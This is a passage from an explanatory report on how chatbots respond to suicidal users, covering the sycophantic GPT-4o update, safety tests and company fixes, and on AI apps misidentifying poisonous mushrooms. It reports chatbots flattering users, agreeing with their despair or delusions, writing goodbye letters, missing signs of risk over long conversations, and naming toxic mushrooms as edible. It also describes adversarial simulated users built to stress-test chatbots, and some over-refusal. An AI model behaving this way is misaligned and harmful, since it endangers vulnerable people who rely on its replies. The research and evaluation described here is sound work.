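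OpenAI changed these scores when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and the model became more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

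OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen enough of the model's behaviour to change its standing instructions overnight. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

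OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reaction. The model had also been trained to win users' approval, so their approval was a poor test of whether it had become too eager to please.

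The update explains few of the deaths, if any. It was available for less than a week, Adam Raine had died two weeks before its release, and Pierre and Sewell Setzer used other companies' models. The version OpenAI restored was still GPT-4o, which the company later admitted had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The episode is better evidence of how training can make a chatbot sycophantic, since the model became noticeably more so in a single release after OpenAI changed what it rewarded.

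### What a long conversation does

If Tomas keeps writing for three months, the model's input will include hundreds of his messages and hundreds of the chatbot's sympathetic, agreeing replies. A sudden change of tone would be an unlikely continuation of that text.

A chatbot's earlier replies can influence its later ones even when nobody is upset. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment with 48 tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, succeeded on 43 when the researchers left its own earlier replies out of the input, and on 33 when they kept them in. Mistral-7B also did worse when its replies were kept in, while the drop for Llama-4 Scout was small enough to be chance.

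OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly mentions a suicide hotline when someone first expresses intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

OpenAI did not explain there why this happens. The most likely reason is that developers trained their models mainly for short exchanges. Most safety tests use single messages or brief conversations, according to *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) and *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). If the training data was similar, the safety training would not have covered anything like the three months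 in which Tomas confided in the chatbot. But this is an inference from how developers test their models, since they rarely publish what their safety training contains.

Cheng and colleagues tested chatbots by having a language model play 50 invented patients, each with a script that moved gradually from everyday worries to demands that a chatbot should resist. Each patient talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns, and a conversation ended as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary. The chatbots did so in 87.3% of conversations, on average at turn 9.21. When the simulated patient instead adapted to each reply and pressed on any weakness, the average fell to turn 4.64. More than half of the failures in the scripted conversations were false guarantees such as "you will definitely be fine", while language that approved of self-harm was less common.

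The scripts behind these figures became more demanding as they went on, so the message at turn nine was harder as well as later. The figures therefore don't show that safeguards last about nine turns. The same problem affects the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, who ran 810 simulated conversations of up to ten turns with nine models. Ratings of worrying behaviour rose as the conversations progressed, steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression. But the researchers had told the simulated users to look for failures, so these users would tend to push harder over time.

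*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. The researchers took excerpts of up to 20 messages from the real chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. For each user message in an excerpt, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and scored its reply. They discarded that reply before testing the next message, so the model's replies never changed the conversation. They then added more of the same log before each excerpt. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

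After accounting statistically for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, Moore and colleagues found that each additional 100 messages went with a fall of about four percentage points in replies that discouraged harm to the user or others. This suggests that the chatbots were not simply imitating bad replies already in the log.

This result calls for caution, partly because the self-harm stretches came from only six people. Some logs were too short to supply 350 extra messages, so the two percentages come from somewhat different sets of conversations. The model was also continuing chats that another model, mostly GPT-4o, had helped to write, and it might never have reached the same point on its own. Even if the result is accurate, length had a limited effect. Three in ten replies already failed with 20 messages or fewer, and adding hundreds more messages raised that to about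 four in ten.

OpenAI has since announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to address risk that emerges gradually.

### Characters and memories

A companion chatbot usually has a written description of its character, which the software places before the conversation each time the model replies. Suppose Tomas, who is suicidal, is talking to a character described as a devoted friend who always takes his side. A reply that questions his thinking would be out of character, and one that gives him a helpline number even more so. The model can therefore follow the description exactly and still fail to help him. To prevent this, the developer has to train the model to drop the role in a crisis, or add separate software that interrupts the conversation.

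Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between simulated suicidal users and the public versions of two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four general chatbots. On their measure of how often a chatbot referred the user to crisis help, the companion apps scored 5.4% and the general chatbots 82.9%. The companion apps did offer plenty of non-judgmental listening, as one would expect of characters built to be friends.

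But the particular character seems not to matter much. On Character.AI, Liao and colleagues tested a best friend, a therapist and a character called Bully Cheerleader, all on the same default model. For each character, between 85.0% and 92.5% of conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour, and the therapist did worst. If the fault lay mainly in the role's script, the therapist should have done best. The cause may be the underlying model or instructions that apply to every character, but the researchers could not tell which because they saw only the finished products.

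General chatbots can also take on a role that nobody formally assigned. Qwen3.5, one of the models in the DelusionEval tests, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Moore and colleagues found that it frequently justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction, metaphor or role-play. In one case, it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love, a distinction that doesn't help a user who believes the story.

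Memory features carry all this into the next conversation. A language model retains nothing from one chat to another, so products such as ChatGPT store notes or pieces of old conversations and add them to the input of a new one. If Tomas comes back the next day with a question about an essay, the model's input may already include a note that he feels invisible to his friends and understood by the chatbot.

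Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured a milder version of this. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a study chatbot for their ordinary questions, asking about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked several models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without material from those chats, and checked how often the advice avoided saying that the person had done anything wrong. A stored profile of the user increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, which suggests that part of the effect comes from having any conversation history at all.

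None of those dilemmas involved suicide. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. There is one more hint that ChatGPT behaves worse than its underlying model. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same histories again, without ChatGPT's memory or standing instructions, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behaviour such as endorsing a false belief, compared with 86.2% in the original logs. The missing memory could explain some of the gap, but so could the researchers' deliberate choice of stretches where the original replies were bad.

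### Detection without action

Some weeks later, Tomas writes that he doesn't see much point in anything. A classifier, a separate program that scores messages for signs of self-harm, gives this one 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer has to decide which scores count as a warning and what should follow. The software could record the score, show a helpline, block the chatbot's next reply, hand the conversation to a more cautious model or alert a person. If it only records the score, Tomas gets the same reply he would have got without a classifier.

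The safeguards OpenAI described in August 2025 left a gap of this kind. OpenAI wrote that its software automatically blocked replies that its classifiers judged to violate the safety training. Some got through, usually because the classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. A small team of human reviewers handled users who seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, and could ban them or contact the police. The company described no such review for users who might hurt themselves, and it did not refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy. In those cases its safeguards depended almost entirely on the model's reply, and approval training and a long conversation may already have made the model more likely to agree with the user.

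In Raine's case, OpenAI's software missed the danger in his last photograph and may also have produced hundreds of warnings that led to no action. A better classifier would help only with the first problem.

A company has some reason to be careful about acting on a classifier's warning. If a service handled a billion messages a day and its classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce a million false alarms daily. People might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them. These are good reasons not to send the police to Tomas over a score of 0.62, but they hardly justify doing nothing, because a helpline notice or a more careful reply does little harm when the alarm is false.

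A chatbot can also recognise the danger and still respond harmfully in the same reply. It can tell Tomas that it is worried about him and, in the next sentence, agree that his friends don't deserve him. Liao and colleagues scored separately whether each chatbot recognised the danger and whether it behaved harmfully. With users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in every conversation, yet 65% of those conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. Across the four general chatbots, recognition was only weakly associated with less harm (a correlation of −0.165).

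### Did the users steer the chatbots?

Another explanation for much of this is that the users led the conversations. People in despair look for someone to talk to, and a chatbot is available at two in the morning. They raise the subject of suicide themselves, return to it, ignore replies that change the subject and respond to those that agree. On this view, the logs record the course of an illness, and the chatbot mostly repeats what the user has said. Pierre himself proposed the bargain with Eliza, and OpenAI's defence against the Raines relies partly on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts.

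The explanation claims both that the user determines what the chatbot writes and that what the chatbot writes doesn't affect what the user does. These two claims need different evidence.

The first claim is partly true. In each of 482 simulated conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues rewrote the user's message just before the first seriously worrying reply to make it calmer, then had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less worrying. Simulated users with no mental illness also got safer replies than vulnerable ones did.

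But users can't be the whole explanation. The DelusionEval tests kept users' words fixed, and the replies still got worse as more of the conversation was included. Given the same messages, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70% of the relevant replies and GPT-4o in 30%. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that users and chatbots influenced each other. They also ran their experiment in reverse, replacing the chatbot's worrying reply with a safer one and letting the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less worrying too, and a small difference lasted through the five exchanges they followed.

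The second claim is much harder to test, because a simulated user can't be harmed. The best real logs are in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and conversations tended to go on much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may get more of it. The study didn't include users who came to no harm, so it can't show whether their chatbots were less sycophantic.

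Complete records from before and after a person started using a chatbot would help show whether it contributed to their distress. If the rival explanation is right, the distress should have been growing at much the same rate beforehand, and it should rise no faster after agreeing replies than after questioning ones. If the chatbot contributed, the rate should change after its replies, not before them. Some doubt would remain even then, because people may send their darkest messages and get the most agreeable answers on their worst days.

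A randomised comparison would give stronger evidence. Giving suicidal people a deliberately worse chatbot would be unethical, but companies already test new versions on only some of their users. A company could check whether users given a more sycophantic version went on to write more about self-harm than the others did. Suicides would be far too rare to compare, but messages about suicidal thoughts might be common enough if the groups were large. OpenAI ran such a trial before releasing the April 2025 update and reported that users seemed to like the new model, but it did not report whether they became more distressed.

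## How often do chatbots answer suicidal users badly, and have the fixes helped?

No reliable figure exists for how often chatbots answer suicidal users badly in ordinary use. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent, and researchers have scored thousands of test replies. Multiplying OpenAI's estimate by the failure rate in those tests would give a meaningless number, because most of the tests use questions or conversations chosen for their difficulty.

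### From a percentage to people

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* turns this into a number of people, which implies about 800 million weekly users:

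800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

By February 2026 OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, that makes at least 1.35 million people a week.

OpenAI's weekly estimate doesn't give a yearly total, which could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people came back every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each time.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 500,000 in every billion, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a chatbot answered a hypothetical 99% of them well, it would still answer 5,000 of those 500,000 badly.

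These estimates depend on software that searches for something rare, and OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal intent. Software that catches 90% of them finds 1,350. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, bringing the raw count to about 2,350, more than 50% above the true number. Analysts can correct for this only if they know the false-alarm rate very precisely. The estimates also miss anyone who is suicidal and doesn't say so.

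### What a count of deaths can't show

More than 700,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, according to Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*. In a world of about eight billion people, that is roughly nine per 100,000. Applied to ChatGPT's users in late 2025, the rate gives:

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 suicides a year

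If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, we would still expect about 1,400 suicides a week among people who use it in a typical week, and some of those who died would have talked to it about suicide. The figure is rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and income, and suicide rates vary with all three, but no plausible correction would make it small.

The 33 suits before the San Francisco court, not all of which involve a death, therefore don't show whether ChatGPT increases suicides overall, reduces them or has no effect, and the company can't cite their small number as evidence of safety. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 720 more or fewer people would die each year. That is around a thousandth of the world's suicides, spread over many countries, and nobody would see the change in the statistics.

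The calculation does not weaken the evidence in an individual log, though. It estimates how many users will die, but not how many of them ChatGPT will first offer to help with a suicide note. If ChatGPT always behaved as OpenAI intends, it would never make that offer, whatever the suicide rate. This is a good reason to study the replies themselves, which researchers can test without waiting for anyone to come to harm.

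### Tests with single questions

The best-known test comes from Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Thirteen clinical psychologists and psychiatrists rated questions about suicide by how risky it would be to answer them, as one of the researchers explained in the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). The 30 questions covered five levels of risk, from requests for general facts to requests for information someone could use to kill themselves. The team asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* lists the models as ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

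None of the chatbots gave a direct answer to a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. They did worse on the levels in between. ChatGPT answered 78% of high-risk questions, one level below the top, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Gemini was too cautious and generally refused even low-risk questions.

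Some questions should get a direct answer, such as how to find a therapist, but 404 Media reported that the chatbots were hesitant with questions of that kind. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* pointed out that the study used a small panel of experts and no follow-up messages. The study measured how chatbots respond to a user's first question, not how they respond hundreds of messages later, as in Adam Raine's case.

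*Beyond Simulations* (2026) repeated the 30 questions with newer models. DeepSeek V3 answered directly 19% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 22% and Kimi K2 27%, while OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all did so more often. Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, had the lowest rate, 11%, and never directly answered 20 of the 30 questions. These averages mix questions a chatbot should answer with ones it shouldn't, so a low rate can mean either caution or unhelpfulness.

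For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. ChatGPT often gave warnings, but it also wrote goodbye letters for a girl presented as suicidal. The group then put 60 prompts to the model repeatedly and classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. The researchers had picked the prompts to find failures and judged the replies themselves, so the 53% figure is a poor guide to what a typical teenager would see. The letters matter more, because ChatGPT had allegedly offered Raine the same kind of help a few months earlier, and this time it did so without a long history of conversations with the user.

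In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), a Stanford-led team tested whether models such as GPT-4o could behave as a good therapist should. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged delusions, which the team attributed mainly to sycophancy. Larger and newer models had the same faults. The team concluded, reasonably, that language models should not replace therapists. But the study didn't compare using a chatbot with having nobody to talk to, which is the alternative for many users late at night.

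### Tests with whole conversations

Testing a chatbot with single messages can miss failures that appear in longer conversations. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, one of its 2026 models, both ways on suicide and self-harm, and reported the results in the model's system card, a safety report. The model gave a harmless reply to 99.3% of risky single messages, but in longer conversations it responded appropriately only 60% of the time, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way.

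The 60% figure was for the bare model, which other companies can build into their own products. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, the figure was 94%, give or take seven points. The difference comes from the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. A developer who builds a companion app on the same model without such instructions may get results much closer to 60%.

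Not every failure in that 40% was grave. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that in some replies the model discouraged self-harm and recommended human support, but also implied that self-harm does relieve distress or agreed with the user's fears about seeking help. The company changed the system prompt before release to reduce this, but says the change only partly worked.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns between invented users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Most of the researchers were at the mental health company Spring Health. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Of the 1,350 ratings, 30.7% were "Best Practice" and 23.9% were "High Potential for Harm". Most of the others fell in between.

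The most common serious fault was never properly checking whether the user was suicidal or in danger. The chatbot made this mistake in half of the conversations, according to an automated judge whose ratings mostly matched the clinicians'. In 23%, it neither suggested professional care nor encouraged the user to turn to someone they trusted. It gave information about possible methods in only two of the 90 conversations.

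The clinicians also disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time. When they did, it was most often because one gave the best rating and another the worst, so some replies that one clinician considered dangerous seemed exemplary to another. A single percentage of "bad" replies doesn't show these disagreements.

The largest comparison, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), found much better results. It tested 33 models, many with several settings, for a total of 125 versions. Each version talked to the same 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. Most of the patients were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drugs, and the rest were controls. The versions scored between 52.4 and 96.1 out of 100 for handling risk. Claude Fable 5 scored highest overall, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on suicide, with 96.4.

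Here too, the models were weakest at asking questions. They averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, where the worst version scored 22.1. A chatbot can sound caring throughout a conversation without finding out whether the person is in immediate danger.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest on *K-Bench*, with 96.1, but in Anthropic's tests the same model, without a system prompt, responded appropriately in only 58% of conversations. The tests used different conversations, and Anthropic's may have been harder. Differences in scoring alone can also produce a gap this large. If a chatbot has to get 20 things right in a conversation and gets each one right 97% of the time, it will score 97 on a test that marks each item separately. It will score only 54 on a test that passes only flawless conversations, because 0.97 to the power of 20 is about 0.54. Both scores are valid,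 and a company can advertise whichever it prefers.

*K-Bench* has other limits. GPT-4o, the model at the centre of most of the lawsuits, both played the patients and graded the replies. Its grades matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, but on only 77.5% when rating the severity of suicide risk. The researchers checked whether the simulated patients sounded realistic by comparing them with real users, none of whom was at risk. Two authors list the company Kivira Health as their affiliation, and one of them now works at OpenAI. The researchers tested models directly rather than the apps people use, which may add memory and filters, and each simulated patient had only one conversation.

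A cooperative patient is also an easier test than one who pushes the chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues used simulated users who tried to provoke failures, and found worrying behaviour in most of the nine chatbots they tested. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok, whose newest version was the worst of the nine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. Anthropic models had played the users and graded the replies, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did best when the researchers used an OpenAI model instead.

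The test results are more consistent on what goes wrong than on how often. Today's leading models rarely give dangerous information to someone who clearly shouldn't have it, and more often fail by leaving out something they should have said. But the complaints mostly allege that, after weeks or months of intimacy, a chatbot agreed with a dangerous idea or talked a user out of seeking help. A 20-turn conversation with a stranger can't reproduce that history, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would avoid these failures.

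### Evidence that chatbots help

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT-3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty of them, or 3%, said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

Like Pierre's widow, who believed he would be alive without Eliza, the students were judging what would have happened without the chatbot. They were close to the events and may be right, as may she. But a survey of current users can't include anyone who died, and it is unlikely to include people who deleted the app after a bad experience. The students were also using a much older system than today's. The survey makes it plausible that companion chatbots help some suicidal people, but it can't show whether they help more people than they harm.

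A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College, and the others went on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31% among Therabot's users, and both had fallen more than in the waiting-list group.

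Because the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, it can't show how much of the benefit came from the chatbot's advice and how much from getting any attention at all. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. Therabot also differs from the products in the lawsuits in ways that probably matter. Its makers trained it on dialogues written for therapy, and staff watched the conversations and stepped in when something looked dangerous. The trial is good evidence that a carefully built and supervised chatbot can relieve depression, but it isn't evidence about ChatGPT, still less about a character on a companion app.

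It was also far too small to detect an effect on suicide. At the worldwide rate of nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need to follow about four million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths. A trial of people at high risk could be much smaller but would still need many thousands.

### What the companies changed, and who measured it

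OpenAI and Character.AI have made a series of changes since the summer of 2025. Almost all the published measurements come from the companies themselves.

| Change | Date | Reported effect | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT moves conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model | September 2025 | No separate figure | – |
| Parental controls, with alerts to parents | September 2025 | "Encouraging engagement from families", but no figure for harm | OpenAI |
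| Retrained default model (an update to GPT-5) | October 2025 | 65% fewer replies that fell short of policy on suicide and self-harm | OpenAI |
| Character.AI ends minors' direct chats with its characters | November 2025 | No known measurement | – |
| GPT-4o withdrawn from ChatGPT | February 2026 | No direct figure. In an earlier comparison, GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers | Clinicians recruited by OpenAI |
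| Trusted Contact, an alert to a person whom an adult user has chosen | May 2026 | No figure at launch | – |
| Stricter rules for users whom OpenAI's software judges to be under 18 | In use by September 2026 | Better results on difficult test conversations than the previous model | OpenAI |

The October 2025 retraining has the most evidence behind it. OpenAI reported that the new model complied with the company's policy in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. Failures therefore fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, which is close to the 65% drop in real conversations.

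OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate for real conversations, so the 65% reduction doesn't show how often replies still fall short. The current rate would be 3.5% if one reply in ten had fallen short before, or 0.35% if one in a hundred had. That difference is large when the affected group includes more than a million people a week. The company's clinicians also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

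Outside researchers support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, but not its claim about how much. In the DelusionEval tests, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm far more often than GPT-4o did, but still not reliably. OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, but its published chart for these conversations covers users who ask for instructions on self-harm or suicide. Refusing to give instructions is easier than discouraging someone who never asks for any.

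Progress since then has been uneven. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in that model's scores for self-harm and mental health, and noted that the tests measure only whether a reply broke the rules. A dull, unhelpful reply that broke no rule would pass. Anthropic admitted to some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 responded to users who talked about suicide, and dealt with them mostly through the system prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains in conversations where no single message reveals the danger, and describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. These are the right things to work on, given how the deaths came about, but the reported gains come from OpenAI's own tests.

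#### Moving users to another model

When OpenAI announced its crisis routing, it said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, apply safety rules more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Vowels and colleagues later compared 30 pairs of model versions that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and found little support for this claim. More reasoning improved the handling of risk in nine pairs and worsened it in 21, with an average loss of 0.58 points. Extra instructions to behave like a therapist made almost no difference on average, though they helped some weak models a great deal.

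OpenAI had partly changed its approach by then. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company decided to send many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model it had retrained for the purpose. Routing may still help by moving a user away from a model that handles a crisis badly, but only if the software detects the crisis.

#### Telling somebody

Parental alerts and Trusted Contact partly make up for the earlier lack of human review for users who might harm themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user names one person, who has to accept. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, ideally within an hour, and decides whether to send the contact a short alert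 without any details of the chat.

This change best fits the pattern of the deaths, because many families learned what was in the chats only afterwards. If OpenAI's software flagged Raine's messages at the time, as the complaint describes, alerts could have told his parents about the danger months before he died. But both features are voluntary. Teenagers who hide their distress have little reason to link their accounts to their parents', and some adults have nobody they trust enough to name as a contact.

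Human review would also be hard to extend to everyone. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of 1.2 million people a week, that would take 100,000 hours, or about 2,500 full-time staff, which is expensive but feasible for a company of OpenAI's size. A more serious problem is that reviewers would often guess wrong because, as Vowels and colleagues observe, no existing method predicts an individual's suicidal behaviour precisely enough.

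#### Keeping minors out, and retiring a model

Age prediction is meant to protect teenagers whose parents haven't set up parental controls. If OpenAI's software estimates that a user is under 18, the model follows stricter rules on self-harm, romantic role-play and emotional dependence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra follows these rules better than the previous model. But the company ran that test with the protections for teenagers already switched on, so the result doesn't measure whether the software recognises teenagers in the first place. The stricter rules don't apply to a teenager the software mistakes for an adult.

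OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which had done badly in several tests, in February 2026. It had stopped being ChatGPT's default in August 2025, so the withdrawal mostly affected people who had chosen to keep using it, probably including those most attached to it. OpenAI could have studied what they wrote in the following weeks to see whether they were better off with a safer model or felt that they had lost a friend, but it has published no such study.

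Character.AI's ban on minors chatting with its characters is the strictest of the changes and could be the most effective, because it keeps minors from becoming dependent on a character. It would probably have kept Sewell Setzer away from "Dany" if the company had known his age. The ban doesn't protect adults, and the companion apps that Liao and colleagues tested in 2026 still rarely referred suicidal users to crisis help.

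## How have AI tools led people to eat poisonous things?

Most of these cases began when someone photographed a wild mushroom and asked an app or chatbot what it was. A few involve books or chatbot replies about mushrooms, and in one, a man asked ChatGPT about salt. Doctors can usually show that a poison made someone ill, but there is rarely a record of the tool's answer. The suicide cases have almost the opposite gap in evidence, because families often had the chat logs but nobody could show how much the chatbot's words had mattered.

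### Photographs of mushrooms

The best-documented American case is that of William Hickman, from Windham, Ohio. In September 2022 he noticed some mushrooms while mowing and uploaded a photograph to a plant identification app. *Ohio man nearly dies after eating poisonous mushroom found on his lawn* (Christensen, 2023) reports that the app identified them as giant puffballs, which are edible. His wife was wary and put them only on his plate. He ate four and began vomiting uncontrollably about eight hours later. She sent a poison centre a photograph of the mushrooms still in the yard, and its staff told her to get him to hospital. They were apparently destroying angels, one of which can kill an adult. A Cleveland hospital gave him an experimental antidote made from milk thistle, and he needed at least six months to recover.

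Hickman later told a Cleveland newspaper that he would not have picked the mushrooms without his phone, according to *Mushrooming Risk*, a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen. He is the person best placed to know, but there are reasons for caution: he said this after nearly dying, his family had foraged for generations, and he had admired the mushrooms before he took out his phone. Neither account names the app or reproduces its answer, so nobody can check whether it also displayed a warning.

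The evidence from Oregon is weaker. On 28 May 2015 an ambulance took four people to hospital from a property near Sunriver. A 34-year-old woman and two boys, aged 4 and 14, had symptoms, while a 15-year-old boy had eaten the mushrooms but felt well, according to AP (2015). The sheriff's office, in My Central Oregon's *Reported mushroom poisoning case in Sunriver* (2015), described family members "misidentifying them as edible on a phone app". It is unclear from this wording whether the app or the family made the mistake. Some apps at the time were electronic field guides, in which users compared their find with pictures themselves, and the popular naturalist app iNaturalist added automatic recognition only in 2017. Hunter (2024), in *Using AI To Spot Edible Mushrooms Could Kill You*, later wrote that an identification app had indicated the mushrooms were safe. That may be true, but the 2015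 accounts don't establish it, or even that the app used AI.

Public Citizen also quotes Jack Gilbert, a moderator of a Facebook group for mushroom identification. In 2022 Gilbert wrote that a friend had used Google Lens, Google's image search tool, to identify some roadside mushrooms. The tool allegedly identified them as parasol mushrooms and "Choice edible". They were green-spored parasols, which foragers call "the vomiter". The friend and their spouse ate a whole pan of them and were ill for hours. The story is second-hand, but Gilbert knows mushrooms and names both the wrong species and the right one, which is more than the Oregon accounts provide.

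#### Three Chinese cases from 2026

The Chinese cases involve newer tools. In June 2026 social media users were discussing someone who had reportedly fallen ill after asking Doubao, a chatbot from the Douyin Group, about mushrooms picked in a residential compound. Li Liang, a vice-president of the company, replied on 5 June that staff had contacted the user. Luo (2026) reports in *Douyin vice-president Li Liang responds* that Li conceded Doubao had named an edible species, the shaggy ink cap. But Li said the same answer had warned that this species was very easy to confuse with the green-spored parasol, strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they were wild, and explained that a photograph could not rule out a poisonous lookalike.

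This is the company's account and doesn't include the user's version. If Li quoted the reply fairly, Doubao contributed less than Hickman's app did, because the user ate the mushrooms against its explicit advice. The reply was still badly designed because it named something people eat before telling the user not to eat the mushrooms, and a hopeful reader may remember only the name.

The OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* is probably wrong to say that this user's kidneys failed. The entry is machine-written, like the one on the Minab strike that the same monitor mishandled. Li's statement, as Luo reports it, doesn't mention kidney failure. Another man's kidneys did fail that summer in Zhuji, Zhejiang province, and Science and Technology Daily (2026) covered both his illness and the Doubao affair in *“Certified non-toxic by AI”*. The OECD's software may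 well have combined the two cases.

The Zhuji man had picked mushrooms near his home, and an AI tool reportedly told him they were not poisonous. He ate them for lunch and had diarrhoea and aching arms by the afternoon. Doctors found that his muscles were breaking down and his kidneys were failing, and treated him in intensive care until he recovered. The injury is well documented, but the newspaper did not name the tool. On 18 August a reporter asked several leading chatbots about identifying poisonous mushrooms, and all of them warned against relying on their answers. Those responses, given after the case was in the news, don't show what the patient saw.

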